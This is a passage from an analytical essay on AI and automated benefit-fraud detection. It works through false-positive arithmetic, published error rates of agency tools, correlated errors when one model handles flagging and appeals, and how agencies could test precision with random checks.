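Payslips show when a person earned the money, which averaging ignored. Software can read payslips far more cheaply than officers can. Michigan already uses software to scan pay stubs and enter the figures, which staff can then verify.

Suppose averaging produces 1,000 apparent debts among people who worked for part of the year, and only 20 of those people really hid income. A program then checks the dated payslips. It finds undeclared pay for 95% of the people who hid income, but also wrongly reports it for 1% of the others because it misreads a date. It would flag 19 real debts and about 10 false ones, raising precision from 2% to about 66%. That is still too low for a finding of fraud, but an official could check the 29 cases by hand, and about 970 people would never receive a letter. The program can do this only if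 the agency gets the payslips from employers. If the agency demands them from claimants instead, people who have lost their paperwork are no better off than they were under Robodebt.

AI could also help people respond to an accusation by explaining it in their own language, listing the documents that would answer it and drafting an appeal. In the earlier example of 1,000 flags, the share of findings that were wrong fell from 45% to 12% when fewer eligible people failed to clear themselves. Help with paperwork could therefore prevent more wrong findings than a moderate improvement in the flagging software. Stanford Health Policy's *AI Could Ease Looming Medicaid Work-Requirement Rollout* makes a similar case for Medicaid, America's public health insurance for people on low incomes, provided that states deploy the technology carefully.

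Some states are introducing chatbots that answer questions about Medicaid eligibility, and advocates warn that there is little evidence of safeguards, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026). If a chatbot wrongly tells a woman that she doesn't need to report a new job, it creates a mismatch that another program will later flag. If the agency keeps a copy of the conversation, it can record the mismatch as its own error instead of hers.

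### How often the new tools are wrong

Agencies have published very few error rates for language models in casework. One is for a DWP tool that matches the medical conditions people report when they claim Employment and Support Allowance, a benefit for people whose illness limits their work. The department says the tool has been 87% accurate since it switched to a newer language model. Novara Media's *How Labour Is Using Biased AI to Determine Benefit Claims* objects that this figure is based on only 360 cases, while the tool has processed over 780,000 since July 2020.

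If the department chose the 360 cases at random, the true accuracy is probably between 83% and 90%, so the number of cases is not the main problem. But a single accuracy figure doesn't show which way the mistakes go, or whether they fall more often on people with rare conditions. It also measures the matching of conditions, which is a simpler judgement than whether somebody is entitled to money. If a fraud detection program were wrong about 13% of eligible people, it would wrongly flag 130,000 of every million.

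Staff are supposed to catch the mistakes. GB News' *DWP explains how new AI tool will make decisions* reports that a person makes the final decision on each claim and that the tool has saved 42,500 working hours, a little over three minutes per case. If a proper check of the match takes longer than that, either staff are not making one or the saving would disappear.

The American figures measure money instead of accuracy. Michigan's reader did 17,500 reviews in three months and found $150,000 in potential errors, which is less than $9 per review. If each household had been due $300 a month, that would be about 3% of one month's benefits, well below the national error rate of 10.62%. The reader may have missed most of the errors, or many errors may arise only later, when a family's income changes. Michigan has not disclosed how often the reader wrongly flags a case. Nevada's supplier says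 its software helped staff find $130,000 a month in overpayments, and the state says nobody has wrongly lost benefits or had them delayed. Neither has said how many cases the software flagged.

These tools should be compared with the staff who do the work now, who also make many mistakes. SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Audit Finds Errors in Administrative Sanctions and Benefit Withholding Process* (2026) examined cases in which America's Social Security Administration considered withholding benefits as a penalty for false statements or failures to report. Staff and systems had made errors in 75% of the sampled cases (168 of 225, chosen at random, according to Empire Justice Center's *OIG Audit of Reviewed Administrative Sanction Cases*). This is not a rate of false accusation, because a mistake in processing a penalty does not always mean that the person was innocent. Still, an AI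 tool could be well short of perfect and improve on current practice, though confirming this would require testing both on the same files.

### When checking costs almost nothing

Investigators' time has always limited how many people an agency can investigate. If an investigation costs £100 and catching an ineligible person saves £1,000, an agency that counts only its own money will investigate anyone more than 10% likely to be ineligible. If an AI agent does the same work for £1, that threshold falls to 0.1%, and the agency could investigate a thousand people to find one who is ineligible. This doesn't reduce the burden on the other 999, who still have to find their bank statements and worry about the outcome.

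Screening more people also lowers the base rate among those checked. Suppose investigators follow up only tip-offs, and 30% of the people they look into are ineligible. If they used a check with a likelihood ratio of 18, 89% of the people it flagged would be ineligible. If they ran the same check on all claimants, that share would fall to 27% at a base rate of 2%, and to 8% at 0.5%. Australia's department lowered the base rate in a similar way when it moved from the most promising files to hundreds of thousands of weaker ones.

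One advantage of checking everyone is that no group attracts suspicion merely because officials looked at it more often. The harm from a wrong flag also depends on when the claimant gets involved. Michigan's reader checks files the department already holds, before any money goes out, so a wrong flag that staff quickly clear may not harm the applicant. A wrong flag does more harm when the program can send letters or withhold payments by itself.

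### More data, more coincidences

Joining more databases can strengthen a case against somebody, but it also gives innocent people more chances to look suspicious. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, modelled a system that watches 1,000 indicators and flags anyone who matches at least 15. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each one. Their chance of matching 15 particular indicators named in advance is about 3 in 10³⁵, but that figure greatly overstates the strength of the evidence, because the system flags people for matching any 15.

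But the system accepts any 15 of the 1,000. An innocent person matches 5 on average, and the number varies from person to person in roughly the pattern statisticians call a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, unrelated events. By that formula, 0.0226% of innocent people match 15 or more, which is about 226 people in a city of a million. If the agency adds indicators of the same kind and keeps the threshold at 15, the number of wrong flags grows very fast:

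| Indicators | Average matches by chance | Innocent people flagged per million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 226 |
| 1,500 | 7.5 | About 10,300 |
| 2,000 | 10 | About 83,500 |

Doubling the data multiplies the wrong flags by about 370. If the agency also doubled the threshold to 30, only about one innocent person in four million would match by chance. The danger therefore comes from adding data without resetting the threshold. Pollanen concludes that beyond a certain scale no adjustment of the threshold can prevent failure, which seems too strong for benefit checks. The model counts every indicator equally, whereas an agency can give an employer's dated wage record far more weight than a dozen weak signs. The model also does not cover how often real fraudsters match. The drawback of a higher threshold is that fraudsters must leave more traces before the system flags them.

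Resetting the threshold is also harder when indicators overlap. Pollanen gives the example of tracking location across 10,000 small map squares in a city. People who visit one square tend to visit its neighbours, so the 10,000 squares carry about as much information as 64 independent ones. Benefit data overlaps in a similar way. Moving house often can innocently produce three warning signs at once: several addresses, a gap in bank records and an out-of-date electoral entry.

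To show the effect with real people, Pollanen took 30,162 records from an American census dataset and chose 15 indicators, such as self-employment, long working hours, a capital loss and foreign birth. The dataset contains no known fraudsters, so Pollanen treated every flag as wrong. People matched 2.43 indicators on average. A threshold of 5 indicators flagged 13.8% of them, compared with the 10.0% that the formula predicts for unrelated indicators. A threshold of 8 flagged 0.31%.

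The threshold also changed how wrong flags were distributed across groups. Asian and Pacific Islander men matched an average of 3.68 indicators, compared with 1.49 for Black women. At a threshold of 3, the rule flagged these men 4.1 times as often as these women. The ratio was about 15 at a threshold of 5 and 107 at 7. The last ratio is uncertain because the figures imply that the rule flagged only 46 of 601 men and one of 1,399 women, but the rise from 3 to 6 is based on larger numbers. A stricter rule flags fewer people but concentrates the errors on those who match the most indicators, and who they are depends on which indicators are chosen. Pollanen's list included high income and graduate degrees. A list that a benefits agency might use, such as frequent moves and several part-time jobs, would single out other groups.

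### One model at every stage

An agency that buys a language model to select cases may also want to use it to review the flags and consider appeals. If the model reads a two-week payslip as one week's pay, which doubles its estimate of the person's income, it will probably make the same mistake at the review and again at the appeal.

Suppose an agency wrongly flags 1,000 people for fraud, and everyone who isn't cleared on review appeals. If a separate reviewer clears 70% of them and a separate appeal body clears 70% of the rest, 90 people still have a wrong finding at the end. If one model does the flagging, the review and the appeals, everyone still formally gets a review and an appeal, but the model can repeat its own mistakes. If 80% of its wrong flags come from mistakes it repeats every time, those 800 people are never cleared. If the other 200 are cleared at the same 70% rates, 18 of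 them remain, so 818 people have a wrong finding.

Running the model several times and taking the majority answer would remove its random errors, but not a misreading it makes every time. A model from another supplier might help, though it may have learned the same errors from similar training data. The agency can find out by testing the second model on files it knows the first got wrong.

A human reviewer is less likely to repeat a misreading only if she opens the payslip. Older systems gave staff a code or a score, which explained so little that a careful official had to look at the file. A language model can write a clear paragraph with dates, amounts and a conclusion, and a busy official may read that instead of the documents. This could worsen automation bias, though it is not yet known whether it does in benefits offices. An agency could test this by adding files with known mistakes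 to the normal work of two groups of reviewers, giving only one group the written explanation, and comparing how many mistakes each group catches.

### When fraudsters use AI too

An error rate describes how a system performed on the people it checked at the time. Chad Bungard, a senior official in the office that investigates fraud against America's Social Security Administration, said that "the criminals are looking towards AI to commit fraud" (Graham, 2026, *AI 'is changing the game' in fraud threats and prevention efforts*).

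Suppose software looks for visible faults in payslips, such as sums that don't add up. It finds one in 60% of forged payslips and 2% of genuine ones, a likelihood ratio of 30. At a base rate of 2%, a flag is right 38% of the time. Forgers then use AI to produce cleaner documents, and only 6% of forgeries contain a visible fault. The likelihood ratio falls to 3, and a flag is right about 6% of the time. Honest claimants are flagged as often as before, but they now receive nearly all of the flags.

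The base rate can also rise. If gangs use AI to file thousands of false claims, a flag becomes more likely to be right, as it was during the pandemic. An agency that relies on last year's test cannot tell whether the base rate has risen or fallen. It needs to repeat its random checks every month and apply its stopping rule to the latest results.

### Screening ten million people

*AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing the performance a task requires with the performance a model can realistically reach, before anyone builds the system. The paper draws on 774 cases of AI in use, many of which had done harm. A fairly good transcript, for example, is enough for a voicemail but not for a court case. The same comparison is possible for a fraud check.

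Suppose an agency screens 10 million people, of whom 50,000 (0.5%) are ineligible, and wants 90% of its flags to be correct. If the software catches 90% of the ineligible people, it flags 45,000 of them, so no more than 5,000 eligible people can be flagged. That is a false positive rate of at most 0.05%, or about one in 2,000 of the 9,950,000 eligible people. The likelihood ratio must therefore be at least about 1,800, meaning that the software must be about 1,800 times as likely to flag an ineligible person as an eligible one.

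| False positive rate | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 497,500 | 8% |
| 1% | 99,500 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 9,950 | 82% |
| 0.05% | 4,975 | 90% |

All four rows assume a sensitivity of 90%. HMRC's travel match wrongly flagged just under 1% of eligible parents in its pilot, so a check would have to wrongly flag about a twentieth as many to reach 90% precision here. If the software caught only half of the ineligible people, its false positive rate could be no higher than 0.028% for the same precision. If the true base rate were 0.25%, a false positive rate of 0.05% would give a precision of 82%.

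Two ordinary checks could reach the target together. If one wrongly flags 5% of eligible people and the other 1%, and their errors are unrelated, both will wrongly flag only 0.05% of eligible people. Together they would also have to catch 90% of ineligible people. If their errors had a correlation of just 0.1, both would wrongly flag about 0.27% of eligible people, and precision would be about 63%. A program that reads payslips could matter most here, because the dates on a payslip are evidence that a match between two databases doesn't contain.

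A supplier's accuracy figure cannot show that a system meets such a limit, especially if half the test cases were fraudulent. A direct test is to run the software without acting on its flags, pick 500 flags at random and find out whether each was correct. If at least 462 were, precision is very probably above 90%, since a system at exactly 90% would do that well less than one time in twenty. The people checking the cases need evidence that the software did not use, and they must not treat a failure to reply as proof of fraud. They should also receive some unflagged cases, without being told which they are, so that they have no reason to presume fraud.

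Checking the people the software flags doesn't reveal how many ineligible people it missed, and measuring the false positive rate takes far more work. If an agency checked 6,000 randomly chosen eligible people and the software had flagged none of them, the agency could be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.05%. But a system with half that rate would fail this test nearly 80% of the time, because it would flag at least one of the 6,000. If the agency instead checked about 39,000 people and allowed up to 12 wrong flags, that system would pass about 80% of the time, and a system with a rate of 0.05% would pass about 5% of the time. A random sample of that size would also contain about 195 ineligible people, enough to estimate sensitivity to within about four percentage points.

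That would be a large exercise, but it would cover less than 0.4% of the ten million people. Britain does much less random checking of the benefit loans on which it has used machine learning since 2021. Beyond the Vote (2026), summarising a letter to MPs from the department's permanent secretary, reports that officials review some randomly chosen requests but that the department has no formal programme of random enquiries to measure how many are fraudulent.
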